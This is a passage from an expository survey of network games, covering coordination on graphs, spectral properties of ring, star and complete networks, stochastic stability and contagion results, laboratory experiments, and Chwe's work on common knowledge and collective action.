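# Network games: how who sees whom shapes what players know, which equilibria they reach and how fast they learn

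## Games, graphs and what a player can see

A network game is a game whose players sit at the nodes of a graph. A link between two players may mean that each player's choice affects the other's payoff, that each can see what the other does, or both. Economists use such games to study how technologies spread and who contributes to local public goods. Engineers use them to design power grids and wireless networks that run without a central controller.

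Suppose six firms stand in a ring and each trades only with its two neighbours. Each must adopt technical standard A or B and sees only its neighbours' choices. If two neighbours both use A, each earns 1 from the link between them. If both use B, each earns 0.7. If they differ, the one using A earns nothing and the one using B earns 0.5. A firm's payoff is the sum of its earnings from its two links. The four numbers come from Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), who ran about 1.1 million simulations of a game with this payoff table in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*

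### The basic terms

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. In the example, these are the six firms, the standards A and B, and the sums just described. *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) adds information, meaning what a player knows when it acts, and defines a strategy as a rule for choosing an action based on that information.

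A best response is the action that pays a player most, given what the others do. A firm whose neighbours both use A earns 2 with A and 1 with B, so A is its best response. If one neighbour uses A and the other B, the firm earns 1 with A and 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 with B, so it should take B. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, give the general rule. Write π_AB for the payoff of playing A against B, and likewise for the other three cases. Then B is the strictly better choice when the share of neighbours on B exceeds

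p_B = (π_AA − π_BA) / (π_AA + π_BB − π_AB − π_BA).

With the numbers above, p_B = 0.5/1.2 = 5/12, or about 42 per cent. Because this is less than half, B is the better choice for a firm that thinks its neighbour is equally likely to use A or B. Game theorists call such an action risk-dominant. The example is useful because B is the safer standard, yet all six firms would earn more if they all used A.

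A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. If all six firms use A, each earns 2, and a firm that switched alone would earn 1. If all use B, each earns 1.4, and a firm that switched alone would earn nothing. These are the ring's only equilibria in which no firm randomises, because a firm on A with a neighbour on B always earns more by switching.

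In economics, complete information means that every player knows the whole game, including the network and all payoffs, and knows that the others know it. Firm 1 then knows that firm 4 sits opposite, what firm 4 would earn from either standard, and that firm 4 knows as much about firm 1. It may still not know which standard firm 4 has picked. All the games in Bramoullé and Kranton's survey have complete information and simultaneous moves. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026) instead uses "complete information" for players who observe the actions of all their neighbours, and "limited information" for players who typically observe only some of them.

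The standards game is one of strategic complements, because a firm gains more by using B when more of its neighbours use B. In a game of strategic substitutes, a player gains less from an action when more neighbours take it. Jackson and Zenou (2012), in *Games on Networks*, illustrate substitutes with a book that is easy to lend. A player who buys it gets 1 − c, where c is a cost between 0 and 1; a player who can borrow it from a neighbour gets 1; and a player who does neither gets 0. A player therefore prefers to buy only if no neighbour does. In equilibrium, no two buyers are neighbours, and every player who doesn't buy has a neighbour who does. On the ring of six, that allows either two buyers on opposite sides or three in alternate places.

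### Payoffs, news and ignorance

Each firm in the ring earns from the same two neighbours that it sees, so one set of links plays two roles. A network can play three separate roles in a game.

A graph can determine the payoffs in a game. In Jackson and Zenou's definition, a link means that one player's action affects the other's payoff. These links form the interaction graph. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) uses a compact form that covers many economic models, in which player i's cost depends only on its own strategy and a weighted sum of its neighbours' strategies.

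A graph can show who gets information from whom, in which case it is called a communication graph. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), players face one another repeatedly, and the graph determines whose actions each player observes and to whom each can send free messages. Control engineers often study the extreme case in which the communication graph has little to do with the graph of who affects whose payoff. In *Nash equilibrium seeking under partial-decision information over directed communication networks* (2020), Bianchi and Grammatico let a player's cost depend on the strategies of possibly all the others, while the player receives information only from some neighbours. They call this partial-decision information. In a standard example, set out in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2017), firms choose how much to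 sell in several markets. One graph records which firm sells in which market, and another records which firms exchange their production figures. Two firms in the same market affect each other's price even if they don't exchange figures.

The network itself can also be unknown. As Jackson and Zenou point out, someone deciding whether to learn a language does not yet know whom they will meet. Economists usually treat such cases as Bayesian games, in which players best-respond to their beliefs about what they do not know. In *Game-to-Real Gap* (2026), each player works from its own conjecture about the matrix of links, which may be wrong and may differ from the other players' conjectures.

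Researchers often, and reasonably, use the same graph for who interacts with whom and who sees whom, because people tend to see those they deal with. Salehisadaghiani and Pavel (2017), in *A Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Networked Graphical Games*, found that earlier algorithms for finding equilibria either used the same graph for communication and interaction or assumed that everyone's action affected everyone else. Evolutionary biologists distinguish the interaction graph from the replacement graph, which shows whose strategy can replace whose. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* notes that the two graphs can differ but sets the difference aside.

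Which equilibrium players reach can depend on whom they observe, even when the interaction graph stays the same. *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2010) models a workplace as a network in which a worker's performance depends on the lowest effort among the worker and his or her colleagues, minus the cost of the worker's own effort. Workers copy the best performer they can see and occasionally make mistakes. If they see only their own colleagues, the whole firm ends up at the lowest effort, whatever the shape of the network. A single slacker is enough to start this decline, because the slacker lowers the minimum for everyone nearby while making less effort than they do, and so looks like the best performer in the group. If workers also see beyond their colleagues, outsiders can notice a cluster of hard workers, and high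 effort can take over the firm provided that the network meets a mild condition. *Contagion and efficiency* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2008) had reached a similar conclusion about which action can spread through a network.

The simulations of the standards game point the same way. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues placed between 20 and 60 players on a circle and independently varied how far along it a player's partners sat and how far the player could see. Again the players imitated the best performer in view. Widening the circle of partners made it less likely that everyone settled on the better standard, and widening the field of view made it more likely. A model with a single graph cannot separate these effects, because the two distances would have to grow together. The effect of a gap between the two distances can also change as the gap widens. In some of the simulations in *Evolution of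 cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement*, players interacted only with their nearest neighbours while the range over which strategies could spread grew. Cooperation first fell, then recovered or at least stopped falling.

A communication graph with too few links can also keep a player from getting information it needs. Salehisadaghiani and Pavel give an example with four players in which player 3's cost depends on player 4's action, but information about that action can reach player 3 only through players 1 and 2. Under their algorithm, each player estimates only the actions that affect its own cost. Player 4's action doesn't affect player 2's cost, so player 2 has no estimate of it to pass on to player 3. To prevent this, they require any two players who affect each other to be at most two steps apart on the communication graph.

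Observation can matter even before anyone starts to learn. In *Who Observes Whom*, FayazBakhsh and Fazli (2026) hold the payoffs fixed, vary only who sees whose strategy, and ask which outcomes remain possible if everyone is rational and everyone knows it. Among the six firms, if nobody sees anybody, all 64 combinations of standards remain possible, because a firm can reasonably choose A expecting its neighbour to choose A, while that neighbour chooses B expecting B. If everybody sees everybody, only the Nash equilibria remain. Adding observation links can shrink the set of possible outcomes but never enlarge it.

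### Three graphs and their eigenvalues

Comparing networks by number takes two matrices. The first is the adjacency matrix G, the table of who shares a link with whom: the entry g_ij is 1 if players i and j share a link and 0 if they do not. Let x be a list with one number for each player, such as its level of effort. Multiplying G by x gives every player the total over its neighbours,

(Gx)_i = Σ_j g_ij x_j,

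which is the quantity that a player on an interaction graph responds to. For certain patterns x this summing only rescales the pattern, so that Gx = λx. The number λ is then an eigenvalue of G. If every firm on the ring has the value 1, each has a neighbour total of 2, so 2 is an eigenvalue. If the values alternate between 1 and −1 around the ring, each firm's neighbour total is −2 times its own value, so −2 is another.

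The largest eigenvalue, also called the spectral radius, indicates how strongly the network amplifies a change in actions when players move in the same direction as their neighbours. The lowest eigenvalue indicates how strongly it amplifies a change when players move in the opposite direction to their neighbours. This is why, as Parise and Ozdaglar observe, papers on complements usually state their conditions in terms of the spectral radius and papers on substitutes in terms of the lowest eigenvalue.

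The second matrix is the Laplacian, L = D − G, where D carries each player's degree (its number of neighbours) on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying L by x adds up how far each player stands from its neighbours,

(Lx)_i = Σ_j g_ij (x_i − x_j).

When all players agree, every difference is zero, so 0 is always an eigenvalue of L. The second-smallest eigenvalue, μ₂, is called the algebraic connectivity and is positive exactly when the graph is connected. If all players keep moving towards their neighbours at a rate given by these differences, so that dx/dt = −Lx, the slowest-fading disagreement shrinks in proportion to e^(−μ₂t), so a larger μ₂ means faster agreement.

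Three graphs on six players serve for comparison.

On the ring, the adjacency eigenvalues are 2cos(2πj/6) for j = 0, …, 5, which gives 2, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −2. Every player has two neighbours, so each Laplacian eigenvalue is 2 minus one of these: 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4. The algebraic connectivity is 1.

The star has one hub and five leaves. Suppose the hub has the value h and each leaf has the value l. The hub's neighbours sum to 5l, and a leaf's only neighbour is the hub, so the adjacency eigenvalue λ satisfies λh = 5l and λl = h. This gives λ² = 5, so λ = ±√5, or about ±2.24. In the remaining four independent patterns, the hub has the value 0 and the leaves' values sum to 0, so the adjacency eigenvalue is 0. Each leaf differs from the hub by its own value, so these patterns have Laplacian eigenvalue 1, which is the algebraic connectivity.

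On the complete graph with six players, each player's neighbours are the other five, so the sum of its neighbours' values is the sum over all players minus its own value. The adjacency matrix therefore has eigenvalue 5 for uniform patterns and −1 for patterns that sum to zero, of which five are independent. Since every degree is 5, the Laplacian eigenvalues are 0 once and 6 five times.

| Graph | Links | Degree | Largest adjacency eigenvalue | Lowest adjacency eigenvalue | Algebraic connectivity |
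|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Star | 5 | hub 5, leaves 1 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | −√5 ≈ −2.24 | 1 |
| Complete | 15 | 5 | 5 | −1 | 6 |

The number of links is a poor guide to the other values in the table. The star has fewer links than the ring but a larger spectral radius, because every link runs through its hub. The complete graph has the most links and the lowest eigenvalue closest to zero, since six players who are all neighbours cannot split into two camps with links only between the camps. The ring and star have the same algebraic connectivity, shown in the last column, only because there are six players. *Spectra of complete graphs, stars, and rings* (2016) gives the algebraic connectivity of a ring of n players as 2 − 2cos(2π/n), which falls towards zero as the ring grows, while that of a star stays at 1. With 100 players, the ring's algebraic connectivity is about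 0.004 and the complete graph's is 100.

If firms don't randomise, the standards game has the same two equilibria on all three graphs, all on A and all on B. But if the firms start somewhere else and adjust as they go, the graph may affect which equilibrium they reach and how soon. They might adjust by noisy best response, for instance, usually taking the best response and sometimes erring. Since the early 1990s researchers have asked whether a denser network helps or hurts this kind of learning, and there are informal arguments for both answers. Extra links in a communication graph bring each firm more news, and the rise in algebraic connectivity from 1 to 6 suggests that firms should agree sooner. Extra links in an interaction graph make each firm wait for more of the others to move. On the ring, a firm does better with B once one of its two neighbours has moved to B, but on the complete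 graph it needs three of the other five.

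## Coordination with neighbours in the 1990s: why small neighbourhoods learned faster

The six firms can settle on A or on B. Both conventions are strict equilibria, meaning that a firm that deviates alone loses money. Game theorists had devised many refinements, extra conditions that rule out implausible equilibria, but no refinement can rule out a strict equilibrium, as Weidenholzer (2010) points out in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*. So at the start of the 1990s, game theorists could not explain why a society adopts one technical standard, or one side of the road to drive on, and not the other.

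### Rare mistakes and the safer action

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), both in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica*, dropped the assumption that players reason their way to an equilibrium. In both models, players follow a simple rule, respond to what others have been doing, and occasionally make a mistake. The two papers reached nearly the same conclusion: which convention lasts depends on how many mistakes it takes to upset each one.

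One of Weidenholzer's examples makes the counting easy. With his labels swapped, so that B is again the safe action and A the one that pays best if everybody takes it, a player earns the following from each partner:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 4 | 0 |
| Player plays B | 2 | 3 |

If a share q of a player's partners play B, then A earns 4(1 − q) on average and B earns 2(1 − q) + 3q. The two payoffs are equal at q = 0.4. This critical share, usually written q*, was 5/12 for the six firms. B is the best response when q is above q*, and it is risk-dominant because q* is below one half.

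In each period, every player has some chance of revising its action. A player who revises chooses the best response to what the others are doing now, without trying to forecast what they will do next. If nobody ever errs, the population ends up all on A or all on B and stays there, and the starting point largely determines which. If every player instead has a small probability ε in each period of doing the opposite of what the rule prescribes, neither convention is permanent, because enough mistakes at once can move the population from one to the other.

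Under uniform matching, each player meets all the others equally often. In a population of 100 that starts on A, B becomes a player's best response once at least 40% of the other 99, or 40 players, play B. Forty mistakes are therefore enough to move everyone to B, but moving everyone back takes 60, because A becomes the best response only once 60 of the others play A. If each player errs one time in a hundred, the chance that 40 or more err in the same period is about 1 in 10^52, and the chance that 60 or more do is about 1 in 10^92. The first is about 10^40 times as likely as the second. As the error rate ε shrinks towards zero, this ratio grows without limit and the population spends practically all of its time on B. Mailath and colleagues call the states that survive in this limit long-run equilibria, and Young calls them stochastically stable.

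The players in Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* know less than this. In each period a few of them, drawn at random from a large population, look at an incomplete sample of past play and choose the action that would have done best against it. They don't need common knowledge of the game or of one another's reasoning. In games with two players and two actions, the stochastically stable equilibria are again essentially the risk-dominant ones.

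The result of Mailath and colleagues needs a large enough population. On the complete graph, with q* at 5/12, each of the six firms switches once three of its five neighbours use the other convention. Leaving either convention therefore takes three mistakes, so mistakes do not favour B. With twelve firms, it takes five mistakes to leave A and seven to leave B, so mistakes do favour B.

### Ellison's ring

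If the 100 players begin on A, the theorem guarantees that they will eventually move to B, but at odds of 1 in 10^52 the move would take far longer than a human lifetime. The wait is even longer in larger populations, because the move requires more mistakes. Weidenholzer reports that Mailath and colleagues recognised this problem and illustrated it with the QWERTY keyboard, which has so many users that independent experiments by individuals will not displace it in any reasonable time.

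Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, kept the mistakes and the short-sighted rule but changed who meets whom. In a ring of 100 players, each has two neighbours. If all are on A and one plays B by mistake, half of each neighbour's partners are then on B. That is more than 40 per cent, so a neighbour who gets to revise switches to B. The player who erred might revise first and go back to A, and then B does not spread. But once two adjacent players are on B, each has a partner on B and so no reason to go back. The players on either side of the pair then switch in turn, until B has spread round the whole ring. A single mistake can start this, and if each of the 100 players errs one time in a hundred, somebody errs in about 63 per cent of periods.

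Leaving B is harder, because B can spread back from any two adjacent players who still play it. To prevent this, at least every second player has to err, which means at least 50 mistakes.

Weidenholzer gives the general rule. If each player has k neighbours on either side, k adjacent mistakes are enough to bring in the risk-dominant action, and at least N/(k + 1) mistakes, rounded down, are needed to drive it out of a ring of N players. The risk-dominant action is therefore the unique long-run equilibrium whenever N exceeds (k + 1)². The expected wait for it is of order ε^(−k), whatever the size of the population, whereas with uniform matching the wait is of order ε^(−q*(N−1)), with the exponent rounded up. For 100 players and q* = 0.4, the counts are these:

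| Who meets whom | Mistakes that can take everyone from A to B | Mistakes needed to leave B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets everyone | 40 | 60 |
| Ring, four neighbours each | 2 | at least 33 |
| Ring, two neighbours each | 1 | at least 50 |

Small neighbourhoods learn faster because each player switches once a few neighbours have switched, and a few mistakes in the right place can be enough to start this. Ellison concluded that play depends mostly on history in large populations with uniform matching. Where players meet only a few neighbours, it is more reasonable to think that evolution (experiments combined with short-sighted responses) can determine the outcome.

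A small neighbourhood does not always have this effect. On the six-player star, each leaf has only the hub for a neighbour, so the leaves follow the hub when it errs. One mistake by the hub is enough to move everyone from A to B or from B to A, so both conventions keep occurring in the long run. On the ring of six, one mistake is enough to bring B in, but it takes three to drive it out.

The risk-dominant action, B, can also take over quickly when it needs further mistakes to spread. A main point of *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...* (Ellison, 2000) is that evolution is faster when it can proceed by small steps between resting points. Consider a square grid with its opposite edges joined, on which each player has four neighbours. If two diagonally adjacent players play B by mistake, the two players who border both of them now have half their neighbours on B and switch,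 which makes a square of four. This square is stable but does not grow, because a player just outside it has only one neighbour in four on B. But if one player beside the square also errs, the next player along that side switches too, and the block can keep growing this way until B takes over. The wait is of order ε^(−2), again regardless of the population's size. Leaving B on a ten-by-ten grid takes at least ten mistakes. Economists went on to dispute how long the wait is on other graphs.

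### What the ring settles and what it leaves open

The large gap between the two counts on the ring also makes the result less sensitive to assumptions about how likely mistakes are. Suppose players are more careful when they earn more, so that each errs with probability ε when everyone is on B but only ε² when everyone is on A. A mistake of probability ε² counts as two mistakes of probability ε. In Weidenholzer's example with uniform matching, leaving A takes 40 mistakes and leaving B takes 60. The change in error rates makes these counts 80 and 60, so A is selected instead of B. On the ring of 100, the same change raises the count for leaving A from 1 to 2, against at least 50 for leaving B, so B is still selected.

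He reports that uniform matching is similarly vulnerable to actions that nobody would choose on purpose. If a third action severely harms anyone who meets it, but harms players on A less than players on B, then under uniform matching one player taking it by mistake is enough to make A the best response for all the others. On a ring, the mistake harms only that player's two neighbours, and B eventually spreads back over the affected stretch.

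The ring can change which action players reach in the long run, as well as how fast they reach it. In symmetric games with two actions, the ring and the large mixed population lead to the same action, because such games have a risk-dominant action. With three actions, they can lead to different ones. In an example of Young's that Weidenholzer analyses, uniform matching leads in the long run to an action with a payoff of 7 against itself, while the two-neighbour ring leads to one with a payoff of 8.

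Local interaction gets the six firms to convention B sooner, even though they would earn more on A. This happens because of the best-response rule, under which a player considers the risk of choosing A when a neighbour chooses B. Players who copy whoever does best ignore that risk, and Weidenholzer describes several models in which imitation leads to the efficient convention, both with neighbours and with random meetings. The simulations of the standards game gave similar results when the players could see far enough.

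Letting players leave their current partners has a comparable effect. In a model by Ely that Weidenholzer also describes, players choose an action and one of two islands, and meet only those on the same island. Suppose 100 players are all on one island playing B and earning 3 on average. If one of them mistakenly moves to the empty island and plays A, anyone who joins that player can earn 4, so everyone follows. Undoing this takes 40 mistakes. In a variant by Anwar, each island has limited room. With q* = 0.4, B prevails on both islands if neither can hold more than 60 of the 100 players. If they can hold more, the preferred island fills up with players choosing A, and those on the other island play B.

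### Morris on contagion without mistakes

On Ellison's ring, a mistake is needed only to start the first cluster, which then spreads by best responses. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, removed mistakes and asked which networks allow a cluster to spread by best responses alone. His population is infinite, each player has a limited number of neighbours, and a finite group starts on B while everybody else starts on A. The contagion threshold of a network is the largest critical share q at which some finite group can switch the whole population to B.

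| Network | Neighbours per player | Contagion threshold | Can B spread to all if q* = 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1/2 | yes |
| Square grid | 4 | 1/4 | no |
| Square grid with diagonal neighbours | 8 | 3/8 | no |
| Square grid, all players within two steps in each direction | 24 | 5/12 | yes |
| Line of regions with m players each, every player tied to one in each adjoining region | m + 1 | 1/(m + 1) | no, if m is at least 2 |
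| Hierarchy with m subordinates per player | m + 1 | 1/(m + 1) | no, if m is at least 2 |

Groups whose members interact mostly with each other stop B from spreading. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside the group. If everyone in a group plays A and the group is more than (1 − q)-cohesive, nobody in it ever switches, because each member sees a share of B below q even if everyone outside plays B. On the square grid, the players on one side of a straight line form a 3/4-cohesive group, because those at the border have three of their four neighbours on their own side. B can therefore get past the border only if q is at most 1/4. When players are arranged along a line, the player at the border has one of its two neighbours on its own side, so B can spread if q is at most 1/2. Morris proved that cohesive groups are the only obstacle. If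 B cannot spread from any finite group to the whole population, then the players outside each finite group, however large, include an infinite group cohesive enough to keep playing A.

No network has a threshold above one half. Suppose that, beyond some point, every new convert to B already has more than half of its neighbours on B. Each conversion then removes more links between B players and A players than it creates, so the number of these mixed links falls by at least one each time. That number starts finite and cannot go below zero, so the conversions must eventually stop, but B can reach everybody in an infinite population only if they never stop. An action can therefore spread from a small group to everybody only if its critical share is at most one half. B, with a critical share of 0.4, may do so on some networks, but A, with 0.6, cannot do so on any.

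The table also shows that small neighbourhoods alone do not make the threshold high. On the square grid the threshold rises from 1/4 to 5/12 as the neighbourhood grows from 4 players to 24, and it approaches 1/2 as the neighbourhood grows further. Morris traces a high threshold to two other properties. One is that the number of players within n steps of a given player grows slowly with n, which happens when people's friends are mostly friends with one another. The other is that players far from the starting group all have about the same share of their neighbours on the side nearer to it. An action that spreads outwards quickly at first reaches people who have few links to each other, so none of them has enough neighbours who have already adopted it. This is why the hierarchy has a low threshold. A few long-range links do not lower the threshold much, however. When Morris adds a hierarchy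 to a line on which each player already has many close neighbours, the threshold can still be near 1/2.

When contagion fails, both conventions can persist side by side. For networks with slow neighbour growth, Morris shows that an equilibrium with both actions exists whenever q lies between the threshold and one minus the threshold, which on the square grid means between 1/4 and 3/4. The stable square of four players on B surrounded by players on A is an example. The outcome also depends on how B starts. Lee and Valentinyi studied grids on which every player starts on B independently with some small probability. Morris reads their result as suggesting that the risk-dominant action would then always take over, because a huge grid will contain a patch large enough to grow.

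### Groups, circles and grids in the laboratory

In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus had some subjects play repeatedly in fixed groups of three, where everyone interacted with everyone, and others play with their two neighbours on a circle. Seven of the eight groups settled within a few rounds on the equilibrium that pays best. All eight circles ended on the risk-dominant equilibrium, some of them slowly.

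Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000), in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, extended the comparison to six games of 20 rounds each, with eight independent populations per game. The safe action paid 80 against itself and 60 against the risky one. The risky action paid 90 against itself and 10 against the safe one, so the critical share for the safe action was 0.3. In some games players earned their average payoff across neighbours, and in others the minimum. The closed groups had three players, the two-neighbour circles had eight, and the four-neighbour games, on a circle or on a grid with joined edges, had sixteen.

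Subjects on circles again coordinated less often on the better-paying equilibrium than subjects in closed groups. Counting mistakes does not explain this difference, because the safe action ought to win in both settings. In a group of three, as on a circle, one player choosing the safe action is enough to make it the best response for the other two. Over only twenty rounds, though, the opening choices may matter more than later mistakes. If each person starts with the risky action nine times in ten, everyone starts with it in 73 per cent of groups of three but only 43 per cent of circles of eight, and on the circle any safe choice can spread.

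The number of neighbours on the circle, two or four, made no difference in the long run. The grid produced less coordination on the better-paying equilibrium than the four-neighbour circle, even though the subjects had identical instructions. *Conventions and local interaction structures* (2002), the published version, reports the same three findings. The grid result conflicts with a simple reading of Morris, which predicts that, with a critical share of 0.3, safe play should spread from a small cluster on a circle, where the threshold is 1/2, but not on a grid, where it is 1/4. But the subjects did not start from one cluster. Safe choices scattered over the sixteen positions may have joined up, much as in the random starts of Lee and Valentinyi.

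Other experiments have found that players favour the safe action less. Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, had subjects play a coordination game on networks with only local links, networks with random links, and small-world networks, in which most links are local and a few reach far across. On all three, subjects tended towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium (the one in which everybody earns most), and they chose the payoff-dominant action significantly more often on the small-world networks. These results conflict with those for both Ellison's circle and the circles of Berninghaus and colleagues. Different stakes may explain part of the conflict, since Berninghaus and colleagues cite experiments by Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck in which the risk-dominant equilibrium became more likely as the reward for best-responding grew. They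 also cite earlier work by two members of their own group, in which groups that played for more rounds were more likely to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

Frey, Corten and Buskens, in *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*, tested three competing theories in repeated games on networks. Experienced subjects coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium although it was riskier. Inexperienced groups reached an equilibrium by gradual adjustment, and their chance of ending on the payoff-dominant one did not depend on the shape of the network. Frey and colleagues also examined how subjects reacted when someone departed from an established equilibrium, because the counting argument depends on such departures. The reactions gave them reason to doubt that noise in people's decisions favours the risk-dominant equilibrium.

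## What neighbours know about each other's knowledge: from Chwe's protest networks to 2026

Players in the models of the 1990s respond to what their neighbours last did. People who must all act at the same moment can't do this. Someone thinking of joining a banned demonstration wants to be sure beforehand that enough others will come. Knowing that the others are willing is not enough, because they too will stay at home unless they are sure that enough people will come.

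### Two generals and a lost message

Computer scientists know this as the problem of coordinated attack. Two generals on opposite hills win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. If general A proposes to attack at dawn and hears nothing back, A can't tell whether the message arrived. If general B replies, B can't tell whether the reply arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it. Each further message leaves its sender with the same doubt. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, proved that under any correct plan, whenever the generals attack, the attack is common knowledge: both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end. As *Common knowledge revisited* recounts, they also proved that messages that may fail to arrive can't make anything common knowledge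 that wouldn't be without them, so the generals never attack.

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) adds payoffs and probabilities to a similar problem. Two players choose A or B. On most days they do best if both choose A, and on some days if both choose B. A player who chooses B alone loses more than each would gain if both chose it on a B day. Only player 1 learns which kind of day it is. On a B day, player 1's computer sends player 2 a message, player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost.

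Suppose player 1's computer has sent a message and received no confirmation. The message is more likely to have been lost than the confirmation, with probability 1/(2 − ε), because a confirmation can be lost only if the message arrived. If the message was lost, player 2 has heard nothing and chooses A, so player 1 does better with A as well. If player 2 receives only one message, player 2 then has the same doubt about player 1, and the argument repeats for any number of messages. In equilibrium, the players therefore choose A however many messages get through.

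A long but finite chain of "I know that you know" can thus be a poor substitute for common knowledge. In 1989, Monderer and Samet found a better one, which keeps the endless chain but replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p". Burrell and Schoenebeck explain in *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2021) that players with this common belief behave approximately as they would with common knowledge.

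### Chwe's square and triangle

The philosopher David Lewis and the sociologist Morris Friedell defined common knowledge in 1969. Michael Chwe recalls in Good Authority's *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* that when he studied economics in the late 1980s, most people still thought it was of purely theoretical interest. Scholars of protest mostly worried about free riders, while Chwe asked how people communicate.

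*Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) models people who use a network to tell each other whether they are willing to take part in collective action. The clearest small examples are in a companion paper, *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe, 1999). In that paper, each person has a threshold, which is the number of participants she requires, including herself. People know their neighbours' thresholds and which of their neighbours talk to each other. A person takes part only if she is certain that enough others will, and where several outcomes are possible, Chwe picks the one with the most participants.

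Suppose four people, each with a threshold of three, form a square in which each talks only with the two people next to them. Person 1 talks with 2 and 4, so she knows that all three of them have a threshold of three, which is as many willing people as she needs. But she doesn't know person 3's threshold, which might be five. In that case 3 would never take part in a group of four, and person 2, who talks with 3, would need both 1 and 4 to act. Person 2 doesn't know 4's threshold, so 2 would stay at home, and 4 would stay at home because 4 doesn't know 2's. Person 1 can't rule this out, so she stays at home. The others reason in the same way, and nobody acts.

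If a link between 1 and 3 replaces the one between 1 and 4, there are still four links, but 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle. Each of them knows the thresholds of the other two and knows that those two know each other's. All three take part, while person 4, who talks only with 3, stays at home. Person 1 knows the thresholds of two other people in both networks, but she knows that those two know each other's only in the network with the triangle.

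When links are one-way, a person can know that enough people are willing to act and still not act. Suppose three people each have a threshold of two, and persons 1 and 2 tell person 3 their thresholds but don't talk to each other. Person 3 knows that all three are willing, but nobody acts, because 1 and 2 have heard nothing and 3 knows that they haven't. If 1 and 2 also talk to each other, they act, and 3 joins them.

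That last network is a small case of Chwe's general result about minimal sufficient networks, which get everybody to act but would fail to do so if any link were removed. These networks always form a hierarchy of cliques, or groups in which everybody talks to everybody else. Chwe calls the people at the top initial adopters, those below them followers and those at the bottom late adopters. Links within a clique create common knowledge among its members, and one-way links between cliques let people at each stage learn about the earlier stages.

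The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 bandwagon model is the case in which every clique has one member. Someone with a threshold of one acts alone, someone with a threshold of two follows, and so on. If the first person's threshold rises to two, nobody acts. Chwe (1996) concluded that such models overstate how fragile collective action is, because the collapse depends on news travelling only one way. Two people with thresholds of two who talk to each other can start the chain again.

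*All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game* (De Jaegher, 2009) showed that a population usually has many minimal sufficient networks, and people may not know which one to use. Their place in the network can also make them more cautious than their thresholds suggest. Suppose someone with a threshold of two listens to a clique of three people with thresholds of three. Learning that one of them is willing does not reassure her, because that person will act only if the other two are willing as well. She needs to know that all three are willing, and so behaves as if her threshold were four. De Jaegher's remedy uses this effect. If the highest threshold in the population is t, any t people talk among themselves and everybody else listens to them. This works however the thresholds are spread. With 30 people and a highest threshold of five, it takes 5 × 29 = 145 one-way links,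 compared with 30 × 29 = 870 if everybody talks to everybody.

People may also hear from further away as time passes. In Chwe's dynamic version, after t rounds a person has heard from everybody within t links. When all thresholds equal θ, she acts in round t if the people she has heard from include θ who are all within t links of one another. For the three six-player graphs, this gives the round in which all six act:

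| Everybody's threshold | Ring | Star | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

On the star with a threshold of three, the hub knows after one round that all six are willing, but it has to wait until the leaves have heard about each other. Chwe also compared strong links, which join close friends who tend to know each other's friends, with weak links between scattered acquaintances. In his simulations, strong links worked better when thresholds were low and weak links when thresholds were high. Close friends quickly form small cliques, but news takes longer to travel between circles of friends.

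Chwe's model requires people to be certain, and therefore to form cliques, which is a demanding condition. Burrell and Schoenebeck consider a random network where any two people are linked with probability one half. Each person sees about half of the population, yet the largest clique among 1,000 people has only about 15 members. Their own model replaces certainty with probability and requires only that a large enough part of the population share a belief.

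They illustrate this on a large square grid with its opposite edges joined, where no three people are all linked to one another. In one of two equally likely states, 80 per cent of people are discontented, and in the other 20 per cent are. A discontented person wants to revolt if she thinks it at least 40 per cent likely that half of the population will, and she sees only her four neighbours. If two of them are also discontented, the odds are four to one that discontent is widespread, and if only one is, the odds are four to one against. If every discontented person with at least two discontented neighbours revolts, about 78 per cent of people revolt in the first state and under 4 per cent in the second, so those who revolt have judged their chances correctly.

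### A risky action on a line and on a grid

No rebel on that grid depends on any particular neighbour, and in a large population the individual surprises average out. Coordination is harder when the absence of a single neighbour is enough to make a player lose. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, analyse a game of this kind on an infinite network. The state of the world is high or low with equal probability. The safe action always pays 0. The risky action pays α if the state is high and all the player's neighbours take it too, and otherwise costs β. It is worth taking when the probability of a high state and all neighbours taking the risk is at least

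q = β / (α + β).

If success pays 1 and failure costs 9, q is 0.9.

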